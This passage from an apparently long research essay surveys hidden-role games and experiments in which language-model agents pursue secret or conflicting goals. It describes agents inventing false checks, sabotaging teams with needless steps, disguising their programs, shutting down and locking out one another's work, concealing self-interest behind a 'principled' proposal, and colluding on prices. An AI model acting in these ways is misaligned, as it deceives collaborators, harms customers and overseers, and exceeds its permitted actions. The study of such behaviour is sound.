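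A more serious limit is that the roles and co-players never changed, so a Crewmate may have learned only the habits of one particular Impostor. Training also relied on labelled roles, which the software team doesn't have.

### DeepRole

In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) tested a program called DeepRole against people in five-player Avalon. Three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other, and one member of the Resistance, Merlin, also knows who they are.

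Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. If a majority approves, the team members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds. Resistance members must choose success, but a single Spy can make it fail. Everyone sees how many players chose failure but not who they were. The Spies win after three failures. The Resistance needs three successes, but one Spy, the Assassin, can then still win the game for the Spies by identifying Merlin. So Merlin must steer the Resistance away from the Spies without seeming to know who they are.

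There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to choose Merlin, the Assassin and the other Spy. DeepRole assigns a probability to each of them. After the public history h, its belief in an assignment ρ is

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) · C(ρ, h) · Π πᵢ(h | ρ).

Here b(ρ) is the prior, 1/60 for every assignment, and πᵢ(h | ρ) is the probability that player i would act as observed if ρ were true. C(ρ, h) is 0 if ρ is logically impossible given what has happened and 1 otherwise. The rest of the formula is Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning.

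For example, suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission that fails. At least one of them must be a Spy, which rules out 3 of the 10 possible pairs of Spies and 18 of the 60 assignments. Before any adjustment for how Spies tend to play, the probability of being a Spy rises from 40% to 57% (4/7) for player 1 and falls from 40% to 29% (2/7) for player 3.

DeepRole chooses its actions by counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker. It simulates the rest of the game many times and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If approving a mission has a regret of 30 and rejecting it has 10, it approves 75% of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed with five players.

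The full game is too large to simulate to the end. Serrino and colleagues calculated that players can face at least 10⁵⁶ distinguishable situations. They therefore trained 45 neural networks to estimate each side's chance of winning from different stages, starting with the last stage and working backwards. DeepRole learned only from simulated play. It played worse when the researchers removed both the logical deduction and a feature of the networks.

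They then let DeepRole play on a website for Avalon enthusiasts. Its win rate and the average person's were:

| Fifth player | With four people | With four copies of DeepRole |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 60.0% | 46.9% |
| A person | 48.1% | 38.8% |

The results with four copies of DeepRole come from thousands of observations and show a clear advantage. DeepRole's 60.0% win rate as the fifth player comes from only 80 games, with a standard error of 5.5 points. It was also a Spy in 43 of those games (54%, compared with an expected 40%), and Spies win more often. With the usual mix of roles, its win rate would have been about 58%. This suggests, but doesn't conclusively show, that DeepRole was a better fifth player than the average person.

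The people knew which players were programs. They could chat, while DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. The experiment therefore shows that a program can infer roles from votes and missions alone, but it did not test how well a program can lie or detect lies in conversation.

### Later agents that talk

Later systems go beyond Hidden Agenda and DeepRole by handling conversation. *CSP4SDG* (2025) uses votes and other public events to rule out roles, much as DeepRole does, but also treats what players say as weaker evidence. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), three AI agents typically played six-player Avalon with three students through chat. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) tested language-model agents against GPT-5.4 in Avalon and found that untrained models often struggled to keep their beliefs consistent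 from one round to the next. These results don't show that the newer agents would beat DeepRole when the game is played without conversation.

Rewarding agents for predicting roles still seems useful. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained several small language models on hidden-role games. When they rewarded only winning, progress was erratic. In Avalon, where a reward of 1 would mean winning every game, the reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25. When they instead rewarded a model for inferring players' sides from a partial Avalon transcript, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%.

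The Assassin was the only one of four Avalon roles to improve clearly and steadily when agents were rewarded just for winning. Zhang and colleagues explain that much of the Assassin's success depends on inferring which player is Merlin, so winning is a fairly direct measure of whether it inferred correctly. Their preprint is unfinished, and it describes one training curve as a placeholder. But most of the completed runs suggest, as Hidden Agenda does, that agents find it hard to learn whom to trust when their only feedback is whether their side won at the end.

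### What counts as a solution

Trained agents show only what one learning method found. Determining the best result the majority could achieve requires a definition of optimal play. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hidden-Role Games* that the usual definitions don't work when players don't know their own teammates.

A Nash equilibrium only requires that no player gains by changing strategy alone. When all five players are active in Hidden Agenda, one Crewmate's vote can't jail the Impostor if everyone else abstains. Always abstaining in such votes can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium, even though the Crewmates would do much better by voting together.

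Definitions for teams solve this problem by optimising the team's strategy as a whole, but some also let teammates agree on a secret plan before the game. In a hidden-role game, nobody knows then who the teammates will be. If the players who turned out to be honest could share a secret password, they would identify the Impostor immediately.

Carminati and colleagues instead split each player into two, one who acts if the player is assigned to the majority and one who acts if the player is assigned to the minority. This resembles Selten's suggestion to treat every type as a separate player. Both halves use the same name, so the others see what a player did but not which half did it. The majority chooses the joint strategy x that does best against the minority's best reply y:

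max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)],

where u is the majority's expected payoff. The researchers call the resulting strategy a hidden-role equilibrium.

The order matters because the majority commits first and the minority replies knowing its strategy. If the minority committed first, the majority could pick a long random password and have its members announce it at the same time. The minority couldn't have planned for the password, so its members would give themselves away. Assuming that the majority commits first is pessimistic for the majority, but reasonable for a saboteur that has studied how builders behave.

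### Private messages

Private messages can help the majority even though a player may be sending them to an enemy. Suppose five players each secretly choose 0 or 1. One of them, selected at random, is an adversary, and the other four win only if all five choices match. Without communication, the four can win at most one time in 16. Public discussion doesn't help, because the adversary can listen, work out which number the others are more likely to choose, and pick the opposite.

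With private messages, the majority can win one time in six. A hypothetical trusted mediator randomly picks one of twelve lists: five 0s, five 1s, or one of the ten lists in which a single number differs from the rest. The mediator privately tells each player one number from the list. If the adversary receives a 0, six lists are equally likely. The other players all have 0 in one of them, all have 1 in another, and have numbers that don't match in the remaining four, where they have already lost. Whichever number the adversary chooses, the majority wins in exactly one of the six cases.

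Carminati and colleagues show that players can replace a real mediator with secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to calculate a result from everyone's private information while revealing only the result. This works, with a tiny chance of error, if more than half of the players follow the protocol. Majority players then report honestly and follow the recommendations they receive. Minority players can lie, but only by sending reports that an honest player might have sent.

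This turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and a single adversary who controls the whole minority. If the original game has H histories and at most k minority players, the new one has at most Hᵏ⁺¹ histories, so a computer can solve it efficiently when k is small.

The method needs both private messages and a coordinated minority. For a fixed number of players and an honest majority, the difficulty of calculating the game's value is:

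| | Coordinated minority | Uncoordinated minority |
|---|---|---|
| **Private messages** | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| **Public messages only** | NP-hard | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |

No known algorithm solves every game in the three hard cases in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. These are worst-case results, so a particular game may still be easy to solve.

The difference between public and private messages partly depends on who is playing. Programs can create private channels by encrypting public messages, provided the adversary can't break the encryption. People sitting around a table can't realistically do this, so the harder case, with only public messages, describes them better.

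### Exact solutions of Avalon

Avalon with five or six players is one of the easier cases. Its Spies already know nearly everything about each other, so they gain nothing from being coordinated. By proving that many choices could be ignored, Carminati and colleagues reduced the game from roughly 10⁵⁶ positions to 10⁸ or fewer. They then calculated how often the Resistance wins when it can send private messages and both sides play optimally:

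| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | Too large to solve |

Mordred is a Spy whom Merlin can't see. Percival, a member of the Resistance, sees Merlin and the Spy Morgana but can't tell which is which. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had worked out the four values in the first two rows by hand in 2018, and the computer's results matched his.

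In the version without special roles (first row), the Resistance would win 100% of games if everybody knew who the Spies were, because it could keep them off every mission. With five players, hiding the roles lowers its win rate to 30%.

The majority could lose more from hidden teams in a different game. It can always guess who the enemies are and act as if the guess were right. With two enemies among five players, the guess will be right at least one time in ten, so the majority can always secure at least a tenth of what it would get if the teams were public. Carminati and colleagues prove that in some games it can't secure more. With one enemy among five, as in Hidden Agenda, the worst case is a fifth.

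Merlin's knowledge helps the Resistance a lot, even though Merlin has to hide it. The value of 66.7% with five players equals the chance that an Assassin guessing at random among three Resistance members will miss Merlin. With four Resistance members, the chance is 75%. In these versions, the Resistance can apparently use everything Merlin knows without giving the Assassin any clue to Merlin's identity.

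Actual players do much worse. In the all-human games that Serrino and colleagues collected, the Resistance won about 40% of the time, and it won 34% of games in which all five players were DeepRole. Some of the gap may come from mistakes, but neither group had the tools that the exact solution assumes. The people could chat but presumably didn't run cryptographic protocols, and DeepRole couldn't send messages. We therefore can't infer from the exact solution how much better DeepRole could have played without messages.

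In the table, the Resistance wins 27.8% of five-player games with two Mordreds, even though Merlin can't see any Spies and so knows nothing useful. The win rate would be only 20% if the Resistance won 30% of the time, as it does without special roles, and then lost a third of those wins to the Assassin's guess. Merlin's card still helps because it is different from the other Resistance cards.

A smaller example shows why. Two honest players and an impostor vote to elect one of the three, and the honest side wins if an honest player is elected. If the honest players' cards are identical, they can win only two times in three. If one honest card is red and the other is blue, they can always win by having everyone announce a colour. If the impostor says "red", two players have claimed red, so the honest players elect the one who said "blue". A detail that seems unrelated to anyone's goal can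 be enough to defeat concealment, as long as everyone knows which cards were in the deck.

### When the roles and their number are known

The majority's success in these games depends heavily on such knowledge. In the earlier Avalon example, a failed mission made player 3 look more trustworthy because everyone knew that there were exactly two Spies. If each player instead had an independent 40% chance of being a Spy, the failure would raise that probability to 62.5% (0.4 / 0.64) for player 1. It would stay at 40% for player 3, so the players would have no new reason to trust anyone outside the mission.

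Knowing the number of enemies can also make false claims self-defeating. In *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, Brand (2026) found provably optimal strategies for a version of Werewolf with one enemy, the mafioso, and one Detective, who can secretly check one player's side each round. On the first day, the players use multi-party computation to submit messages anonymously. The Detective's message contains a list of the other players in random order, encrypted so that nobody else can read ahead. Each day the group reveals the next name and votes that player out, while the Detective checks players from the other end of the list. The group therefore never votes out the Detective or anyone the Detective has cleared, and the mafioso doesn't learn who the Detective is.

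The mafioso does better by behaving exactly like an ordinary villager during the day and choosing victims at random at night than by sending a false Detective message. In the language of types, it pools completely in public. A false message would leave two players claiming to be the Detective, which would clear everybody else at once because there is only one enemy. With at least five players, the majority could then vote out both claimants in turn and be certain to win.

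Even with this perfect imitation, Brand's calculations suggest that the mafioso wins with a probability of only about 1/n when the number of players n is large and odd, compared with about √(π/2n) when there is no Detective. With 25 players, that is about 4% instead of 25%. With two mafiosi, one could pose as the Detective while the other posed as a villager, so a second claim to be the Detective would no longer clear everyone else. Optimal play for larger mafias remains an open problem.

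The software team doesn't know whether it has zero, one or three saboteurs. Its evidence is also weaker than in Avalon, where only Spies can fail a mission, so a failed mission proves that a Spy took part. A broken release may be a builder's mistake. In all of these games the two sides want exactly opposite results, so no player resembles the newcomer who only wants to mine cryptocurrency.

The exact solutions favour the saboteur in one respect, by assuming that it knows the majority's strategy in full. In other respects, these win rates would probably make a team too optimistic about its own chances of catching a saboteur.

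## Experiments: language-model agents given secret objectives

In Avalon and ordinary Werewolf, anyone who learns a player's role also learns its goal. In *Even More Deception*, however, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf and secretly changed one player's objective without changing its role. A villager could now be working for the werewolves, and another player who checked that villager's role would still see a villager.

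### Werewolf with a disloyal player

Each game had two werewolves and six players on the village side: four ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Every night, a werewolf chose a victim, the Seer learned one player's role, and the Doctor protected one player, possibly itself. Every day, the players debated for up to eight turns and then voted in secret. A player with a majority of the votes left the game without revealing its role. The village won if it eliminated both werewolves, and the werewolves won once they were as numerous as the other remaining players.

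The player under study had one of three objectives. The loyal objective was the game's usual one, for the player's own team to win. The selfish objective was only to be alive at the end, whoever won, and the hostile objective was for the player's own team to lose. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of objective, role and model, using four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini.

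| Objective of one village-side player | Village's win rate | Settings with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | About 71% on average | – |
| Selfish | 14 points lower on average, 37 at most | 1 of 12 |
| Hostile | Up to 57 points lower | 12 of 12 |

The 12 settings pair each of the three village-side roles with each of the four models. A fall is significant here if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

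The 57-point fall came from a hostile Seer, and for every model the village did worst when the Seer was hostile. An ordinary Villager who secretly supports the werewolves doesn't know who they are, but the Seer can find out, and other players tend to believe it. In the reasoning that Fauchard and colleagues read, hostile Seers built trust by reporting real checks and later invented false ones, much as Sobel's enemy adviser tells the truth until the stakes are high. But the researchers read only the three most typical pieces of reasoning for each objective, so we don't know how many hostile Seers did this.

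Selfishness did the most damage when the Doctor was the selfish player. With Qwen, a loyal Doctor protected itself 6% of the time and a selfish one 38%. With Gemma, the rate rose from 15% to 70%. The only significant fall with a selfish player was for the Doctor on Qwen, though the falls for the Doctor on the other three models narrowly missed significance. Selfish players also revealed their roles less often. They were not significantly more likely to survive, perhaps because a player who says little can look like a werewolf.

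With 30 games per setting, the experiment could easily miss a real fall of 14 points. It would need about 200 games with each objective to have an 80% chance of detecting one. But the 12 settings together include 360 games with a selfish player, and the average fall across them is nearly three times its standard error. This holds even if we count only 120 separate loyal games, because the researchers reused those across roles. So a selfish player probably hurts the village, but we can't tell much from the data about which roles matter.

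Surprisingly, a selfish Werewolf seems to have helped its own team with two of the models, since the village won only 40% of those games with Gemma and 33% with Qwen. A selfish Werewolf still needs the werewolves to win to survive, so its goal is closer to its team's than a selfish Villager's is.

The village loses far more often when one of its members has a goal that isn't in the rules, but we can't attribute all of those extra losses to concealment. A hostile Villager turns six against two into something closer to five against three, and the village would have one fewer vote even if everybody knew who was hostile. Separating the effect of concealment from that of the lost vote would have required games in which the other players had this information.

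### Private reasoning and public talk

Before each public statement, the models wrote private reasoning that the other players couldn't see. Fauchard and colleagues tested whether a player's objective showed in either kind of text. They converted each text into a long list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the lists into three clusters without using the objectives, and the researchers checked whether each cluster contained mostly one objective.

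Embeddings of the players' private reasoning separated by objective for every role and model, although selfish and loyal Werewolves were harder to tell apart. Embeddings of their public statements largely overlapped across the three objectives. Only hostile Werewolves stood out slightly, because they sometimes announced their role to get themselves voted out. A second embedding model gave similar but less distinct results. There was no consistent link between a player's objective and how often it spoke.

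The result for private reasoning is less impressive than it sounds, because sorting these texts by objective may partly be a matter of finding the sentence the model copied from its instructions. Several of the examples that Fauchard and colleagues print begin by restating the assigned objective, for example "My sole objective is survival."

The overlap in public talk doesn't prove that the talk contained no clues. Statements in a debate differ mainly in whom they accuse and which recent events they respond to, so an algorithm that looks for the largest differences may group them that way. A program trained on labelled examples might find subtler differences. The researchers' own counts contain one clue, since loyal Seers revealed their role or the result of a check in 53% of their statements, compared with 37% for selfish Seers and 45% for hostile ones.

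A selfish Seer is therefore about 1.3 times (0.63 / 0.47) as likely as a loyal one to make a statement that reveals nothing. Four such statements would favour selfishness by about 3 to 1 if they were independent. But the other players can't do this calculation, because a Seer who reveals nothing looks to them like any other player. An analyst who knows the roles and has hundreds of transcripts could probably tell selfish Seers from loyal ones better than a player could during a single game.

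The players were very bad at detecting the disloyal player. The number of votes against it hardly changed with its objective. The researchers also asked every player, twice a day, whether anyone was a "Rogue" whose true objective differed from the normal one for its role. They explained the selfish and hostile versions and told the players not to report werewolves who were only playing their role. For every model, role and objective, more than 90% of the other players' answers were that there was no Rogue.

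Part of this failure may come from the players' prior beliefs. They knew there were exactly two werewolves, but nobody told them how common Rogues were. If a villager behaved oddly, they already had a good explanation: the villager was a werewolf. The software team would make a similar mistake if the newcomer who wants to mine cryptocurrency behaved strangely and the team took them for a saboteur.

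The players also lacked the best evidence of who was hostile, because votes were secret. Hostile players voted very differently from loyal ones, and DeepRole relied on public votes in Avalon. The Werewolf result is therefore mainly about talk, which a disloyal player can fake without penalty.

### Software that tracks suspicions

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that might help players work out who is on which side when they can't tell from the debate. The game was Werewolf, with nine players, including three werewolves. The prompts assigned the usual roles and no extra objectives. The program kept a probability for each player's possible roles and adjusted it after public claims, votes and deaths. The size of each adjustment depended on the kind of event and on how credible the speaker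 seemed. The players, all running on the same DeepSeek model, received a summary that included the top suspects.

The village side won 20.5% of 200 games without these summaries and 39.0% of 200 games with them. The two sets of games were paired by random seed. The village lost without the summaries but won with them in 58 pairs, and the reverse happened in 21, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

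It is much less clear that the village won because it had better beliefs. When only the village side received summaries, it won 25.3% of its games. When only the werewolves received them, the village won 31.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but these results don't support the obvious explanation that summaries help villagers find werewolves. Players acted against the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. A prompt that pushed them to follow the program more closely barely raised this figure in a separate test and did not improve the village's results.

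Gao and colleagues do not establish why the summaries helped. The summaries may have made players more cautious. The village side includes a Witch, who can poison one player. Without summaries, Witches used the poison in 29 games and poisoned someone on their own side in 22 of them. With summaries, they used it in 11 games and poisoned someone on their own side in 4. This change affected too few games to explain most of the improvement.

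This study gives a rough idea of how much the public record reveals, though it didn't measure deception directly. When only the village side had summaries, the program's top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. The votes in this game were public, so secret votes can't be the whole reason Werewolf is difficult for language models. However, the program's adjustments were set by hand, and a better method might extract more information from the same events.

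### When a hidden goal counts as deception

Werewolf players expect lies, but nobody in a cooperative team should be lying. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *M3-BENCH*) planted a malicious agent in teams of language models that were answering exam questions, solving arithmetic problems, writing code and doing other standard tasks. They told the agent to make the team's work worse or more expensive while sounding natural and keeping to its apparent role.

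The planted agent used one of four approaches. It argued for a solution that was defensible but inferior, steered the discussion towards a different problem, introduced false background facts, or slowed everyone down with unnecessary checks. The researchers tried these on six sets of tasks, in teams with a coordinator, teams of equals and teams with several layers. All four approaches disrupted the work in all three kinds of team by lowering success rates, slowing responses or increasing the use of computing. The size of the effect depended on how the team was organised.

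The slowing-down approach is a useful test of what a team should monitor. Each extra check may look responsible and the final answer may be correct, but the customer pays for every word the agents produce. Because the saboteur never needs to break anything, a software team that inspected only the finished code would mistake it for a careful builder.

Xie and colleagues report identifying malicious agents with high accuracy, a much better result than Fauchard and colleagues report. Their system questions each agent in stages, using a personality questionnaire and police interrogation techniques, and monitors how that agent affects the others. Persistent questioning may work better than asking the other players to name a suspect. The task is also easier, because any sign of a hidden aim is suspicious in a cooperative team, whereas in Werewolf it may only mean that the agent is a werewolf. Xie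 and colleagues designed most of the attacks themselves, and a saboteur who knew about the questionnaire could prepare for it.

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were strangers rather than teammates. In a simplified map of New York City, 150 Blue agents tried to reach their destinations while avoiding billboards, and 100 Red agents tried to talk them into routes that passed billboards. A Blue agent asking for directions didn't know whether it was talking to a Blue or a Red agent. All the agents started from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers trained both sides over ten rounds on past behaviour labelled desirable or undesirable.

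The share of Blue agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the best round, and the share that visited a billboard never fell below 70.7%. These percentages match 69 and 86 arrivals and 106 billboard visits among 150 agents. If each percentage comes from one simulation, the improvement is 17 agents, or about two standard errors. Because 57.3% was also the highest of ten results, the improvement is weak evidence that the training worked.

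Blue agents ignored more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to go straight to a billboard, yet most Blue agents still ended up at one. Repeated encounters could explain this, since an agent that follows one suggestion in ten has a 72% chance of following at least one out of twelve. However, Sinha and colleagues counted every Blue agent that visited a billboard, whether or not a Red agent had sent it there, so an unknown share of their figure has nothing to do with deception.

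The researchers also gave three language models each agent's route and written reasoning, and asked them to judge how well the Blue agents had resisted manipulation. Agreement was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.65 when the models judged whether an agent was heading sensibly towards its destination. Even with the whole journey on record, a detour engineered by a Red agent can look just like an ordinary wrong turn.

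A simpler approach is to compare what agents announce with what they do. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, built a game in which 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini develop industry and armies, attack their neighbours and use up a shared natural environment. If the environment runs out, everyone loses. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore it. In some versions, each agent declared whom it would attack on the next turn, if anyone, and the researchers counted any mismatch with its next action as a lie.

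By this definition, 44% of declarations were lies when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% were lies when it permitted lying. The researchers distinguished three kinds of lie. In a bluff, the agent announces an attack but doesn't carry it out. In a diversion, it names one target and attacks another. In a backstab, it promises peace and then attacks. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations, while backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

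The 44% almost certainly includes changes of plan. An agent might sincerely announce an attack on a weak neighbour, see on the next turn that the neighbour has armed itself, and attack someone else. The increase of 21 points is better evidence of deception, because agents with and without permission both have reasons to change their plans. The low rate of backstabs is harder to interpret because it is a share of all declarations. Even treacherous agents would have a low rate if they seldom promised peace.

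When agents were allowed to lie, their average survival rate rose from 26% to 40% if they had no record of their neighbours' honesty, and from 32% to 47% if they did. Kreps and colleagues showed that doubt about another player's goal can help both players in theory, but there is no evidence from this game that the same mechanism was at work. Bhandary and colleagues also varied what the agents knew about each other's records and resources, but the basic aims of the game stayed the same for everyone. Their experiment is therefore about hidden plans, which are easier to check against later actions than hidden goals.

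### Comparisons with people

Most of these studies have no human players, so we can't tell from them whether the models are unusually good at hiding goals or unusually bad at spotting them. An exception is *M3-BENCH* by Xie and colleagues, in which fifty people played the same games as the language models, under the same rules.

In Werewolf, people had the highest behaviour score, 87 out of 100, while the models scored between 68 and 84. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with known goals and hidden cards, people scored 72, lower than nine of the 11 models. This fits the idea that people are relatively good at judging what others want and bad at calculating odds. But the comparison is between two different games, and the behaviour score combines several measures, so the results don't isolate either skill.

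The researchers also found that people were more consistent than the models across their actions, reasoning and communication, especially in the games with private information and hidden roles. For example, one reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale, averaged 94 for reasoning and 58 for communication in those games, while people averaged 78 and 85. These scores measure how well each participant reasoned and communicated, so the gap doesn't show that models think one thing and say another. A model that plans well but explains itself badly would get the same result without hiding anything.

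A language model also did the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models being tested, judged the reasoning. The study's checks against human judges and other models were encouraging, but they don't rule out a shared bias.

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. The newest models in *M3-BENCH* date from December 2025, and Fauchard and colleagues used small and medium-sized ones. A more capable hostile Seer might invent more convincing checks, but more capable villagers might still catch it. The results don't show which side would gain more from stronger models, because the disloyal player and the others in the Werewolf games ran on the same model.

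### What an assigned secret can show

When a prompt makes a model a saboteur, we may learn little from its deception about how it behaves otherwise. These experiments therefore can't show how often language models form goals of their own, or whether they would choose to hide them. Only the lies told without permission in the sustainability game come close to such evidence, and they are hard to count because an agent may simply have changed its plan.

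This objection matters much less if the worry is about whoever writes the prompt. A rival company that wanted to sabotage the software project could send a language-model agent with such instructions. The software team would then face the situation in *Who's the Mole?*, and it wouldn't matter to them whether the agent had adopted the goal by itself. Assigning the goal is therefore realistic for that threat. It is still uncertain whether a model would follow the same instructions outside a game, where sabotage would do real harm and the model might refuse.

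The models' training text also presumably includes a great deal about Werewolf. The agents may be repeating familiar bluffs, in which case their skill might not carry over to a negotiation or a software project. But the agents playing villagers were trained on the same material, and it didn't help them identify a hostile teammate. The New York simulation and the sustainability game are less likely to resemble anything in the training text, and even the researchers had difficulty measuring hidden or misleading intentions there. Familiarity with Werewolf is therefore unlikely to explain all the results, although none of the studies tested the same agents in both a familiar and an unfamiliar game.

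The private reasoning a model writes before it acts may not be what causes the action, so Xie and colleagues treat it only as stated reasoning. The main results of the Werewolf experiment don't depend on this reasoning. Selfish Doctors protected themselves more often, hostile players voted differently, and villages with a hostile member lost more games. Without the reasoning, we would lose the explanations, such as the hostile Seer's plan to earn trust before abusing it.

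Even if the written reasoning were accurate, it might become less so once somebody used it to catch saboteurs. The players in these games had no reason to hide anything when writing text that their opponents would never see. Reading it is like keyhole plan recognition, which works on agents that don't know about the observer. A hostile agent that expected the software team to read its reasoning could write what a builder would write, and the experiments don't show how well current models could sustain that pretense.

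## Experiments: language-model agents with undisclosed or conflicting goals

The hostile players in the Werewolf experiments hid their goals because researchers had assigned them goals that required hiding. Most agents in ordinary use are not given such goals. But one department of a company may assign an agent to work on some code, another department may do the same, and neither agent learns the other's goal. At first, these goals are undisclosed rather than concealed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when the AI developer created this situation with its Claude models.

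### Three migrations of one backend

In each run, three copies of the same model had four hours to work on the backend of a web service, the part that runs on the server. The backend was written in Python, and each copy had instructions to move it to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. All three could make changes on the shared server, including to one another's accounts.

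The copies soon found that something kept undoing their work. According to Anthropic, every model it tested quickly assumed the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies began shutting down each other's programs and wrote software to do so automatically. Some disguised their programs as routine system software or as another agent's work. In many runs, one copy ended the conflict by locking the others out.

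In other runs, the copies worked out that they had conflicting instructions. They left written explanations and apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop, while the remaining episodes never settled.

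| Model | How the runs ended | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Dozens unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Dozens unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled | Usually within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled, sometimes by force first and then by truce | Usually within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, sometimes after force | Usually within two hours |

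Mythos 5's copies reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. In some of these runs, one copy first locked out the others and later restored their access. The truce rate doesn't measure how much damage the agents did before the conflict ended. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

### How colleagues come to look like saboteurs

An example shows how three agents with ordinary tasks could become convinced that they were under attack. Suppose one agent thinks a second is equally likely to be a saboteur or a colleague with different instructions. In any given hour, it expects a saboteur to shut down the first agent's program with probability 0.9 and a colleague to do so with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the first agent should be 75% sure that the second is a saboteur after one shutdown, 90% sure after two, and 96% sure after three.

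The 0.3 figure is wrong because a colleague that believes it is under attack will retaliate about as often as a saboteur would attack. Once the fight has started, further shutdowns are therefore almost no evidence of which type the agent faces. Two colleagues can each become 96% sure that the other is a saboteur from evidence that their own retaliation produced.

Because colleagues here behaved like saboteurs, bad behaviour was weak evidence of a bad goal. This reverses the imitation problem, in which saboteurs behave like builders and good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a good goal.

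Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other copies were trying to do. Each copy knew it had been told to replace the backend, which was a clue that the others might have been told to replace it too.

An agent can explain this to the others in one short message. The message is cheap talk, since a saboteur could also claim to be following orders. But a half-finished Go backend on the server would support the claim, because an agent that only wanted to cause trouble would have little reason to write one.

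### Ignorance, concealment and a self-serving test

Hidden goals did not cause all of the loss in these runs. The three tasks were incompatible, so at least two of the three instructions would have gone unfulfilled even if every agent had known everything from the start. Measuring the harm from not knowing would require comparing these runs with others in which each agent began with a list of everyone's tasks, and Anthropic reports no such comparison.

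The truces suggest that much of the fighting happened because agents didn't know the others had conflicting instructions. They stopped fighting once they recognised this, even though the instructions still conflicted. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the models that were best at working out the others' goals may also have been more willing to make peace.

Concealment did a different kind of harm. An agent that disguised its program hid who had done the damage, though anyone could see from its code which language it wanted. The other agents then had to search for the cause and might blame the wrong agent. The disguise also made an innocent explanation harder to believe later, because an agent with a legitimate task would not seem to need a disguise.

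In several Mythos 5 runs, an agent concealed something subtler, its self-interest in a proposal it made to the others. The Rust agent proposed choosing an objective criterion, and the agents agreed to a contest to test how well the backend performed in each language. In its private reasoning, the Rust agent noted that Rust would probably win and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure because it gives the desired result. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their own tasks.

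By that stage, the other agents knew the Rust agent's goal. It hid only its reason for preferring a performance test to, say, a test of maintainability. It's unclear how much this deceived the others, who were copies of the same model and presumably also knew that Rust programs tend to run fast. They may have accepted a test they expected to lose because it offered a respectable way to end the conflict.

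The people who wanted Go or TypeScript have more reason to complain. Their agents gave up the tasks under an unenforced agreement that no human had approved, and the agent that stood to gain chose the criterion. A run like this counts as a truce in the results.

Agents can also harm outsiders by being open with each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight sellers with the same wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that they all paid 10 wholesale and that a price war would hurt them all. Sharing what they knew about each other's payoffs made it easier to cooperate at their customers' expense, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

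*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* found less collusion in a similar game with three sellers, who could broadcast messages to each other. Prices rose or stayed high in only four of 15 runs. This happened in one of the five runs with plain instructions, three of the five in which the prompt also gave the sellers a patient, long-term outlook, and none of the five with advice about long-term returns but no such personality. Five runs per version are too few to tell which wording matters, but the results suggest that sellers don't always collude as readily as Anthropic's did.

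### One lying source in four

The agents in the migration were too suspicious. Anthropic also tested whether its models could be too trusting.

A listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, each covering part of the situation. The scouts were scripts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The researchers never told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

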